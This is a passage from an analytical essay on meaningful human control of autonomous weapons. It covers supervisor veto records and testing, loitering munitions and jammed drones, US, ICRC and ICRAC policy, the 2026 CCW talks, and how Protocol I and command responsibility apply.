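Douer and Meyer regard low scores as a warning to governments that promise to keep a human involved. In their simulations, the human share falls below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as good. The simulated operators defer to the machine because that gives the best results; the model assumes that they are perfectly rational and know how good the machine is.

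The model gives the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only veto it, since both reach the same decisions from the same information. But the scores match because the model ignores time, and running out of time stops an attack only if the attack needs approval. The model also assumes that the operator's behaviour is stable, an assumption that would not have held for Mackworth's watchers.

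Douer and Meyer also discuss an earlier measure with the opposite fault. It defines a person's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before her choice made a difference. If a supervisor's key works, her choice already makes a difference, so N is 0 and she scores the full 1 even if she is asleep. Neither measure depends on whether she would have noticed an airliner.

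### How much a record without vetoes proves

A long record without a veto suggests that the supervisor is inattentive, and we can calculate how strongly. Suppose one engagement in 100 is wrong, and an attentive supervisor vetoes 80 percent of the wrong ones and never vetoes a proper target. The chance that she vetoes any given engagement is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The chance that she vetoes none is 0.992⁵⁰, or about 67 percent, over 50 engagements and 0.992⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 percent, over 500. An inattentive supervisor never vetoes anything, so her chance is 100 percent in both cases.

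Fifty engagements without a veto, like those on the ship, are therefore weak evidence that the supervisor is inattentive. If a navy initially thought she was equally likely to be attentive or inattentive, it should now put the probability that she is inattentive at 60 percent. After 500 engagements without a veto, it should put that probability at 98 percent.

These results depend heavily on how often the weapon is wrong.

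| Engagements | Chance of no veto if attentive, with 1 in 100 wrong | Chance of no veto if attentive, with 1 in 1,000 wrong | Chance of no veto if inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 96% | 100% |
| 100 | 45% | 92% | 100% |
| 500 | 2% | 67% | 100% |

If a weapon errs once in 1,000 engagements, we learn no more from a record of 500 engagements than we did from the earlier record of 50. The more accurate the weapon, the longer a navy has to wait to learn anything about the person watching it, and she may also be more likely to stop watching if the weapon is very accurate.

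It is generous to assume that she never vetoes a proper target, since people often reject good advice in experiments. If she wrongly vetoed even 2 percent of proper targets, her chance of getting through 50 engagements without a veto would fall from 67 percent to about 24 percent. A record with no vetoes would then be stronger evidence that she wasn't paying attention. The calculation also treats the weapon's errors as independent. If one faulty sensor produces all of them in the same week, a supervisor might go through hundreds of engagements without an error to catch.

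An investigator can learn much more by finding out which targets were wrong. If all 50 were proper targets, which would happen about 61 percent of the time, the supervisor had nothing to veto, and her record is no evidence against her. If one wrong attack got through, an attentive supervisor had a 20 percent chance of missing it, while an inattentive one was certain to miss it. If three got through, an attentive supervisor had less than a 1 percent chance of missing all three, but this stronger evidence is available only after the weapon has attacked three wrong targets.

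### Planted test cases

Airports have a similar problem, because real bombs in luggage are so rare that a screener may never see one. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should flag it as she would a real one. The software then shows her a message that it was a test and records whether she caught it.

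A navy could keep the same kind of score by showing simulated airliners on the console. The attentive supervisor in the calculation above would catch about 16 of 20 planted airliners, and the inattentive one would catch none. The navy would need about 2,000 engagements to get 20 real errors from a weapon that is wrong once in 100 times. The researchers in Skitka's experiment also arranged the aid's failures in advance.

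The navy would still need many tests to measure a supervisor's catch rate precisely. If she catches 16 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. To be reasonably sure that she catches at least 99 percent, the navy would have to see her pass about 300 tests in a row. It would also need to record how often she vetoes proper targets, because a supervisor who vetoes everything would pass every test.

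Tests also change how people search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people looking for objects in cluttered images missed about 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Frequent tests make errors seem common, so a supervisor may do better on them than she would on an ordinary watch. This matters less if the tests are unannounced and never stop, because an airliner might then appear at any time on any watch, and the tests help keep her ready as well as measure her readiness.

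Mistakes that nobody has thought of are harder to plant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them, and whether her intervention works. A planted airliner with a civilian signal is detectable, but the Tornado looked like a missile on the Patriot crew's screen, so the crew might have passed every airliner test and still fired.

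Testing on a live console can also be dangerous. A screener who wrongly flags a bag delays a passenger, but a supervisor who mistakes a real missile for a planted error and vetoes the engagement may lose the ship. A planted airliner could also distract her from a real attack. The navy could run the tests only when no threat is nearby, but then it would learn little about how she performs during an attack.

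Because a test must never launch anything, it will probably stop at the console. A supervisor who sees the airliner and presses the key in time will pass, even if a loose cable behind the console would keep her veto from reaching the missile. Someone also has to test the connection between the console and the missile.

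## Loitering munitions and drones whose abort option can lapse

On a ship, the signal from the veto key travels along a short cable. An operator supervising a drone from many kilometres away depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam in the middle of an attack. If the drone continues the attack after losing the link, the operator can no longer stop it.

The option to abort can lapse with loitering munitions, which *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) defines as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use sensors to hover over targets, detect them and explode into them. A crew can launch one before anyone has found a target, and it circles until a target appears. Bode and Watts examined 24 types, which at least 16 states had acquired between them. Manufacturers advertise most of these types as having a human in the loop, with an operator who authorises each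 strike, monitors it through a two-way data link and can call it off.

### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes two loitering munitions that give people very different roles. The older one, Harpy, dates from the 1980s and attacks radars. Before launch, someone programs it with an area to search and the radio frequencies to look for. It flies there, circles, and dives on a matching transmitter. IAI advertises that a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists only one sensor for it, a radio-frequency seeker, so it has no camera to show anyone what is next to the radar.

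If the target radar switches off, Harpy breaks off its dive and goes back to circling without needing a command from an operator. The radar's crew are therefore the people best placed to stop it in its last seconds, and they can save themselves for as long as they keep the radar off. If human control of weapons were judged only by who could have stopped the attack, the people under attack would have some control, which is hardly what anyone means by the term.

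IAI's descriptions of Harpy have varied. In 2015 a company spokeswoman told the lawyer Dan Saxon that a person was always in the loop when IAI's weapons acquired targets. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), Saxon compared this claim with the company's promotional material and concluded that the last human decision is to launch the weapon. Ten years after the spokeswoman's statement, IAI's *HARPY* (2025) still called it "fully autonomous and independent". This description is good evidence of what the weapon can do but weaker evidence of how armies use it. Bode and Watts note that nobody outside those armies seems to know whether they have used Harpy in an autonomous mode.

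Harop has cameras instead. Its operator sends it to the target area, looks at the video, and picks something to attack. Harop then tracks the target and dives by itself, and IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists the ability to abort among its features. So the operator is in the loop until she picks the target, and on the loop during the dive. (Some analysts credit Harop with attacking radars unaided as well, but IAI advertises it as a weapon with a human in the loop.)

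| | Harpy | Harop |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flight time | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| What the operator sees of the target | No image | Video from day and infrared cameras |
| What picks out the particular target | The weapon, using frequencies set before launch | The operator, using the video |
| What can stop the dive | The weapon, if the radar goes silent | The operator, if the link works |
| Last moment for an abort | No fixed time; it depends on the radar going silent | No figure in IAI's brochure |

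The weapons database Deagel describes the Harop operator as monitoring the attack until the target is hit. Janes reported that IAI promised "control up to the last moment" for Mini Harpy, a smaller weapon that combines a radar seeker with a camera. This cannot be literally true, because even with a perfect link the operator's chance to abort ends before impact. Suppose a munition dives at 100 metres a second. The picture takes half a second to reach the operator, she needs one second to see a problem and press the key, the command takes half a second to travel back, and the weapon needs two seconds to pull out. Aborting therefore takes four seconds, so she cannot respond in time to anything that first appears when the weapon is less than 400 metres from its target.

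Even a clear picture does not always settle what the target is, because a bus full of military volunteers looks much like any other bus from the air. In 2016, according to Watts and Bode, a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that an Azerbaijani Harop had hit such a bus and killed seven of the volunteers.

### Drones that finish the attack without a link

Both sides in Ukraine jam each other's drones heavily, and a pilot who loses the video feed just before impact will usually miss. One solution is to let the drone fly the last stretch itself. Miller notes that by 2025 Ukraine relied heavily on semi-autonomous armed drones, partly because it was short of soldiers. According to Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, pilots in June 2026 still flew the drones to their targets by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final approach. Valle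 adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

Citing an analyst from Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reported in August that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that could complete an attack after Russian jamming had cut them off from their operators. In September, УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026) described AI that also helped drones and missiles navigate and correct their routes under jamming.

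Russia may have built at least one drone with no abort option at all, rather than one that can lapse. The wreck of a cheap Molniya drone that struck a Ukrainian facility had a camera and a computer but no control antenna, according to Litnarovych (2026) in *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*. If that is right, nobody could have recalled the drone at any point after launch. The wreck doesn't show how the drone found its target, though. A person could have chosen the building beforehand and loaded a picture of it.

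Armies want drones that carry on after losing contact with their operators, because an enemy with a jammer could stop any drone that broke off, much as a radar crew can stop a Harpy by switching off the radar. But the operator of a drone that carries on cannot stop it either while contact is lost. Someone decides before the flight whether the drone will carry on or break off, and that decision is one of the causes of any later attack.

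### What the UN reported about the Kargu-2

Many news stories in 2021 suggested that a drone had killed people in Libya with nobody supervising it. They relied on a few sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. The Panel described an offensive that the Tripoli government had announced in March 2020 against Khalifa Haftar's forces. It reported that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops, and it named the Kargu-2 as an example of such a system, alongside other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2 is a seven-kilogram Turkish quadcopter that can fly for about half an hour. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

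The Panel found that Turkey had transferred the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of the embargo, and it counted the weapon among those used in the fighting. But it did not state in this passage that the link was off during any particular attack, or that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The word "or" leaves unclear which weapons hit which convoys, and the government's forces were also firing howitzers and rockets. The Panel's mention of "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's air-defence systems. Miller goes beyond the report in citing it for the claim that a Kargu-2 tracked and attacked Haftar's soldiers without human intervention.

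In June 2021, the chief executive of STM, the drone's manufacturer, said that the drone could not launch fully autonomous attacks. But Watts and Bode found that STM had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes, and that it began to stress the human in the loop after the UN report came out. STM's account doesn't settle the matter, because the company had reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy while seeking buyers and to play it down afterwards.

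Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an analysis by the journalist James Vincent that quotes the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn as saying, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." A drone that can attack without a link to its operator may still have one, and the operator may watch until it strikes. We therefore can't infer what the operator did from what the weapon could do, just as we couldn't determine from the ship's log whether the supervisor had looked at any of her 50 targets.

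### One flight from lock to impact

Suppose an operator is flying a small attack drone by video, as pilots do in Ukraine. She sees an army truck carrying soldiers towards the front, checks its markings, and selects it on her screen. The software locks on to the truck and steers the drone towards it. The drone will hit the truck in 30 seconds. She can still cancel the attack if her command reaches the drone.

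| Seconds before impact | The link | Does she guide the drone? | Could she change its course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 15 | Up; she has a clear picture and watches it | Yes. She chose the truck and keeps checking it. | Yes |
| 15 to 8 | Degraded; the picture freezes and some commands go missing | Yes, through her choice of truck, but she can check it only when a picture arrives. | Perhaps |
| 8 to 0 | Lost; the software follows the truck alone | Only through her earlier choice | No |
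| 0 | Impact | The hit is the result of her choice, if this is still the truck she chose. | No |

For the first 15 seconds she has both kinds of control. The degraded stage is less clear because either half of the link can fail first, the half that brings her the picture or the half that carries her commands. If she loses the picture, she can still stop the drone but can't see a reason to. She is then like the inattentive supervisor with a working key, except that she isn't at fault. If her commands stop getting through while the picture stays clear, she is like the attentive supervisor whose key didn't work. She may not know which has happened. If the picture freezes on an army truck, she might be reassured and leave the key alone, relying on an image that is five seconds out of date.

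The operator's chance of stopping the drone is hard to estimate. If each abort command has a 50 percent chance of arriving and she has time to send three, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent, assuming the losses are independent. But a jammer that blocks the first command will probably block the next two as well, so sending three may give her little more than the 50 percent chance she had with one.

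Once the link is gone, the operator can't intervene, so if control is the ability to intervene, nobody controls the drone for its last eight seconds. Her control ends slightly before the link does, since she needs time to react. By the same definition, nobody controls a bullet once it has left the barrel. A defender of this definition would probably say that the shooter controlled the shot because she could have held her fire, and that the drone's operator could likewise have chosen another target. That seems right, but it places the operator's control at the moment she chose the target. The abort option then gave her a second chance to decide, which she lost with the link.

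On Fischer's account, she has guidance control of the truck's destruction throughout. Her choice responded to reasons, since she would have left an ambulance alone. If she had selected an empty ditch and the software had steered to it in the same way, the truck would have survived. The jammer removed her power to stop the drone, but she had no wish to stop it, so the jamming didn't affect the outcome. Similarly, the steering fault in Fischer's car example left the driver only one way to go but had no effect on where he went.

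### When the target changes

This assumes that the truck is the same at impact as when she chose it, but much can change in eight seconds.

If the truck turns off the road and the drone follows, the strike happens somewhere the operator didn't expect, but the target is still the truck she chose, for the reasons she chose it. She is clearly still guiding the strike, because she was relying on the software to follow the truck.

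Or a farmer's truck might pull out in front, and the software might lock on to it instead. Her choice explains why a drone was in the area, but not why it hit the farmer. She had neither kind of control over that. In Himmelreich's terms, she controlled a risk but not this outcome, and whether we blame her should depend on whether she knew the software could switch targets.

The hardest case is one in which the drone hits exactly what the operator chose. Suppose the truck she targeted stops, and the soldiers climb out and stand beside it with their hands up. She would have seen them surrendering and aborted if the link had been working, so this time the jammer does make a difference.

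Accounts based on guidance disagree about this case. By Fischer's definition, the operator has guidance control of the hit because the truck would have survived if she had selected something else, though she can plead that she didn't know about the surrender. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons up to the attack, and a drone that follows only the shape of a truck does not respond to a surrender. Their condition seems better for judging a weapon. Fischer's definition correctly traces the explosion to her decision, but it doesn't require the weapon to respond to a surrender that comes after that decision.

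Software might restore some of this responsiveness. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, considers this in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). A drone that looks for weapons could perhaps notice a soldier dropping his rifle, but it might not recognise that a man is unconscious, and a wounded soldier may be unable to drop his weapon. Nasu thinks commanders can largely avoid having to tell fighters from civilians by using the drone only where they expect no civilians, but a soldier may surrender there too. He leaves open whether software could recognise a surrender and suspend the attack, but warns that knowingly using a drone that can't may amount to an illegal order to show no mercy to those who surrender.

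How much the lost link matters also depends on how long the weapon flies without it. Suppose that, once every ten hours on average, something happens near the target that would make a careful person call off the attack. The chance of this happening is about 1 in 4,500 during an eight-second gap and about 59 percent during a nine-hour Harpy flight. The person who launched the Harpy also never chose a particular radar. If someone moves the radar beside a hospital in the eighth hour, the radio signal that the Harpy homes in on will not change.

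However, the figure for the short gap is probably too low, because soldiers are much more likely to surrender when they hear a drone coming than at any other time, and the operator may have lost her video feed in those seconds.

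## Treaty talks and national rules: a judgement made or a veto available

Since 2012, American policy has covered weapons that lose contact with their operators. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications was not to select and attack a target that no operator had chosen. A drone that had locked on to an army truck chosen by its operator was allowed to finish its attack, but not to pick out a farmer's truck instead.

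The Pentagon dropped that sentence when it reissued the directive in 2023. The change may matter little, because the new version still treats a weapon as semi-autonomous only if it attacks targets that an operator has selected. A drone designed to find its own targets after losing the link would count as autonomous, and senior officials would normally have to approve it before development and again before fielding.

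### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to give commanders and operators a way to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers meet this requirement by building a weapon that lets people exercise judgement, whether or not anyone does so at a particular alert. Because the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, the judgement may be that of the officer who decided to switch the weapon on.

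The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) supports this reading of the directive. It explains human judgment as broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. It also quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of a single weapon. Some flexibility is reasonable, since nobody can deliberate over an incoming rocket as they would over a building. But the directive sets no minimum, so a navy can't learn from it whether 12 seconds is too short.

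Other provisions come closer to requiring judgement. People who authorise or operate these weapons must do so "with appropriate care". The services must certify that operators have trained to exercise judgement, and consoles must be easy to understand and show the system's status. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get more input from an operator. An operator's silence then stops the attack, which is the reverse of what happens on the ship. But an airliner inside the intended area would not trigger this rule.

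The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon by the operator's "ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is a limited veto, since an operator might use it only after a first wrong attack. Supervised weapons don't need the senior review if they defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at military equipment ("materiel"). Supervision therefore helps exempt a weapon from review in the situations where the supervisor has the least time to intervene.

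At that review, officials would check that the console, training and doctrine had been shown to allow appropriate judgement. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and the general rule about judgement still applies to them. The Pentagon could also point out that a ship's crew may die while a person deliberates. That argument is weaker for defending remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles, which may have nobody on board. The Department of Defense added this category to the exemption in 2023. The restriction to materiel targets doesn't protect everyone either, because a military aircraft with a crew is still equipment.

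The directive's wording may soon change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite it. The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The memorandum followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommended tightening the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. That confusion matters for a supervisor with a veto, because a promise to keep a human "in the loop" would require someone to approve each attack, which the directive does not require.

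American allies use different wording. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners. Britain's, "context-appropriate human involvement", is even vaguer, because a person can be involved in an attack without judging it or being able to stop it.

### The Red Cross position

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that people design or use to attack human beings. It wanted states to regulate the rest through a combination of measures:

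- limits on targets, for example to objects that are military by nature
- limits on the duration, area and scale of use
- limits on the situations of use, for example to places without civilians
- requirements for how people and the machine interact

The ICRC wants limits on duration, area and scale partly to enable "human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack", and it expects much of that judgement to come from keeping the weapon's task small. It provides for a veto separately, through requirements for interaction that are meant to ensure "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". Supervision would not be "effective" if the supervisor were not monitoring the weapon. A display that counts down from 12 seconds would not meet the "timely" requirement if nobody could recall the missile after the eighth second.

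The ICRC's phrase "a specific attack" is imprecise. In the laws of war an attack may involve many shots, so eight missile interceptions in one minute might count as a single attack. Fifty engagements over a six-week patrol could hardly count as one. The ICRC's wording therefore seems to require several judgements during the patrol but not one for every target, which would suit Miller's warship under mass attack.

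The ICRC's later statements call for these limits to become law. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. They wanted humans to retain control over life-and-death decisions, and they said that letting machines target people autonomously was a moral line nobody should cross.

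### Too little time for doubt

Sharkey helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who campaign for a treaty. In 2018 ICRAC presented his five levels of control to diplomats in Geneva. At level 1, the strictest, the person knows what is happening around the target at the time, has enough time to consider whether the attack is necessary and who else it might hurt, and can suspend or abort it quickly. So ICRAC wants an abort option as well as a judgement made beforehand.

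At level 4, where the ship is, the abort option is all the supervisor has. One of ICRAC's objections is psychological. Sharkey contrasts slow deliberation with quick, automatic reasoning, which serves us well in routine tasks but has four weaknesses:

- It suppresses doubt.
- It invents causes and intentions.
- It looks for confirmation of what it already accepts.
- It overlooks evidence that is missing.

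With 12 seconds, a supervisor has to rely mostly on the quick kind of thinking. If her screen marks an aircraft as hostile and it turns towards her ship, the turn will look like the start of an attack. She is unlikely to wonder why no other ship has reported the aircraft.

This fits what the Patriot crews did better than it fits the experiments, in which trained people sometimes ignored a machine's bad advice. ICRAC's legal objection doesn't depend on psychology. The laws of war require an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt, and they contain a similar presumption for places such as homes and schools. With a level 4 weapon, doubt has the opposite effect, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor is still unsure when her time to veto it runs out.

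A navy could reply by ordering its supervisors to veto whenever they are in doubt, which would formally restore the presumption. But a supervisor needs time to notice her doubt, and on a ship she knows that vetoing a shot at a real missile may kill her and everyone else on board. The order would be much easier to follow for someone supervising a patrolling drone, because a mistaken veto there usually means only a missed target.

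Amoroso and Tamburrini think the level of human control should depend on the weapon and how it is used. They want rules that set a minimum level for each combination, taking account of factors such as the weapon's purpose, its targets, where it operates and for how long. The strictest control would apply unless states had agreed on an exception.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules are meant to support the three roles they give the human: "fail-safe actor", "accountability attractor" and "moral agency enactor". A veto is designed mainly for the first, which is to keep a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. They can therefore accept a veto for defence against missiles, where a malfunction is the main worry and no one's life depends on the decision to fire at a proper target.

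American policy also lets the required control vary with the weapon and its use, but the Pentagon decides for itself what is "appropriate". Amoroso and Tamburrini want a strict rule to apply by default, with exceptions agreed internationally. Their proposal gives more protection, but a government that expects to benefit from autonomous weapons has little reason to accept the strict rule while it waits for others to agree on exceptions.

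Applied to the ship, with its 12 seconds and a working key, the four approaches give different results.

| Approach | A supervisor who judges every target | A supervisor who isn't looking |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, supervised defence | Acceptable | The design is acceptable, though she may have broken the duty of care |
| ICRC position of 2021 | Probably acceptable against missiles, if the area and time are limited | Unacceptable, because the supervision isn't effective |
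| ICRAC | Unacceptable, because the attack goes ahead by default and the time is too short | Unacceptable |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Acceptable against missiles but not crewed aircraft | Unacceptable, because she can't act as a fail-safe |

Only the American standard can be met by a console whose supervisor never looks at it.

### The UN expert group

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. Its most recent task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", meaning it had to draft the contents of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

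The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The word "can" makes the classification depend on what the weapon is able to do, regardless of the supervisor's record. If it depended on whether anyone had intervened, the ship's system would have been autonomous in all 50 engagements, and would have stopped being autonomous the first time its supervisor pressed the key.

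By March 2026 the draft also proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report on ThePrint. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records that delegates had argued about the meaning of that phrase the previous September. The United States has long preferred "judgment", while many other governments wanted "control". A rule requiring both would rule out relying on an inattentive supervisor, who has some control because she could press the key but makes no judgement. It would also rule out relying only on an officer's careful planning of a drone's mission, which involves judgement but may leave him with no control once the link fails.

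However, "context appropriate" qualifies both "judgement" and "control". A government could argue that in missile defence the appropriate judgement is the decision to switch the system on, and the appropriate control is a half-second chance to veto. On that reading, the phrase would permit everything armies already do.

In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate a treaty based on the draft, and by August 2026 more than 70 had done so, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. But on 4 September, the last day of the group's final session, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats were unsure there would be any agreement. The group adopted a report by consensus that day, according to a United Nations transcript of its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, speaking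 at a later preparatory meeting. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks for the organisation Lex International, calls the report "heavily watered-down".

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and many governments hoped it would start treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* shows how many states supported a treaty halfway through the week. But the conference works by consensus, so one state can block a decision that nearly everyone else wants.

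Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank.

| When | What the proposal would have done |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every operative part in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
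| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

States adopted the last version on 21 November. Russia had reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. A Swissinfo extract in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a ban.

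Løvold, who favours a treaty, regards the result as a failure. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward". They disagree less about the facts than these judgements suggest. States agreed to begin drafting a text, but did not agree that it would be binding or prohibit anything. They also left open what it would require of a person supervising a weapon. Spoljaric and Guterres's 2026 deadline will pass without a treaty.

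Governments disagree mainly over whether new law is needed. Russia, the United States and some others say existing law is sufficient. Others see gaps in accountability, In den Bosch told Reuters, because the law places obligations on states and people, not machines. Until they agree, a supervisor's duties depend on her country's rules and on law that states wrote before these weapons were common.

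### The duty to cancel an attack

The most relevant treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also refrain from the attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively compared with its military advantage. Both duties require someone to make a judgement before the attack.

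The same article requires people to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the ICRC's study of customary law (the unwritten rules that bind all states) includes a similar duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

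The word "feasible" ties the duty to what a person can do. Britain said this explicitly when it ratified the Protocol in 1998, declaring that the duty to cancel applies only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. On the ship, the electrician could cut the power to the launcher, but he has no authority to stop an attack. The supervisor whose cable has come loose has that authority but cannot stop the attack in practice. A supervisor with a working key has both the authority and the practical possibility, so she must use the key if she sees that the target is an airliner. These results are much the same as those reached by the philosophers who excuse John for not saving the child from shark-infested water.

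Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians, and a navy that relies on a supervisor to catch mistakes is hardly taking constant care if she is reading a novel instead of watching. She might argue that nothing had "become apparent" to her, but that would be a poor defence for the navy. It is less certain that she personally broke the duty to verify the target, because the commander who switched the system on may be the one who "decided upon" the attack. The duty to cancel an attack is broader. Article 57 doesn't limit it to planners and decision-makers, so it can apply to a supervisor who came on watch at midnight.

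Article 57 doesn't require every weapon to have an abort option. An army may lawfully fire an artillery shell that nobody can recall. But attackers must take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons, and a commander can't avoid the duty to cancel an attack simply by choosing equipment that makes cancelling impossible. If a commander has two equally good drones and only one lets an operator abort the attack, he should generally use that one near civilians. The abort option matters more the longer a weapon flies, because a target that was lawful at launch has more time to become unlawful.

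Article 41 protects soldiers who surrender by forbidding attacks on a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. Failing to look is a weak excuse here too. But if a drone's video feed fails through no fault of the operator, she cannot recognise a surrender, and the person to scrutinise is then whoever sent out a drone that could not recognise one either.

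### Commanders and the crimes of others

International law can also punish a commander for crimes he neither ordered nor took part in. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes him responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent them or, if he was too late, to have them investigated.

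In its Čelebići case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined effective control as the material ability to prevent and punish crimes, so rank alone is not enough. This is close to what Fischer and Ravizza call regulative control, since it depends on what the commander could have done. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader, over murder and rape committed by his troops in the Central African Republic. Two years later its appeals judges acquitted him, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what he could do as a commander in another country.

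Command responsibility may not cover a commander who could have switched off a weapon and didn't, because the doctrine requires somebody else to have committed a crime. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and a weapon has neither, so when its software mistakes an airliner for a missile, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. He also can't meaningfully punish a machine. He can take it out of service, but that only prevents future attacks.

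The doctrine's knowledge requirement is also difficult to apply. A commander may know that the weapon picks a wrong target once in 100 engagements, but not which engagement it will be. The doctrine developed around cases where the commander knew something more specific, such as that a particular group of soldiers was about to shoot prisoners.

Adding a supervisor gives the commander a human subordinate, but this solves the problem only in an unlikely case. If the supervisor recognised the airliner and deliberately let the attack continue, she may have committed a war crime, and a commander who had reason to expect this could be responsible for not stopping her. She is much more likely to have missed the airliner because she wasn't looking. That is negligence, which is generally not enough for a war crime, so a commander who tolerated her inattention would escape this form of responsibility.

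Other law covers part of the gap. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it will kill an excessive number of civilians can be guilty of a war crime. National military law can punish carelessness, as American law does through the offence of dereliction of duty. Under the expert group's draft of March 2026, responsibility and accountability could not be transferred to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed this principle, which would stop a government from blaming the software but would not create an offence with which to charge the commander or the supervisor. The state is easier to hold responsible, because under Protocol I it is liable for all acts by members of its armed forces. It could owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no court could convict anybody.
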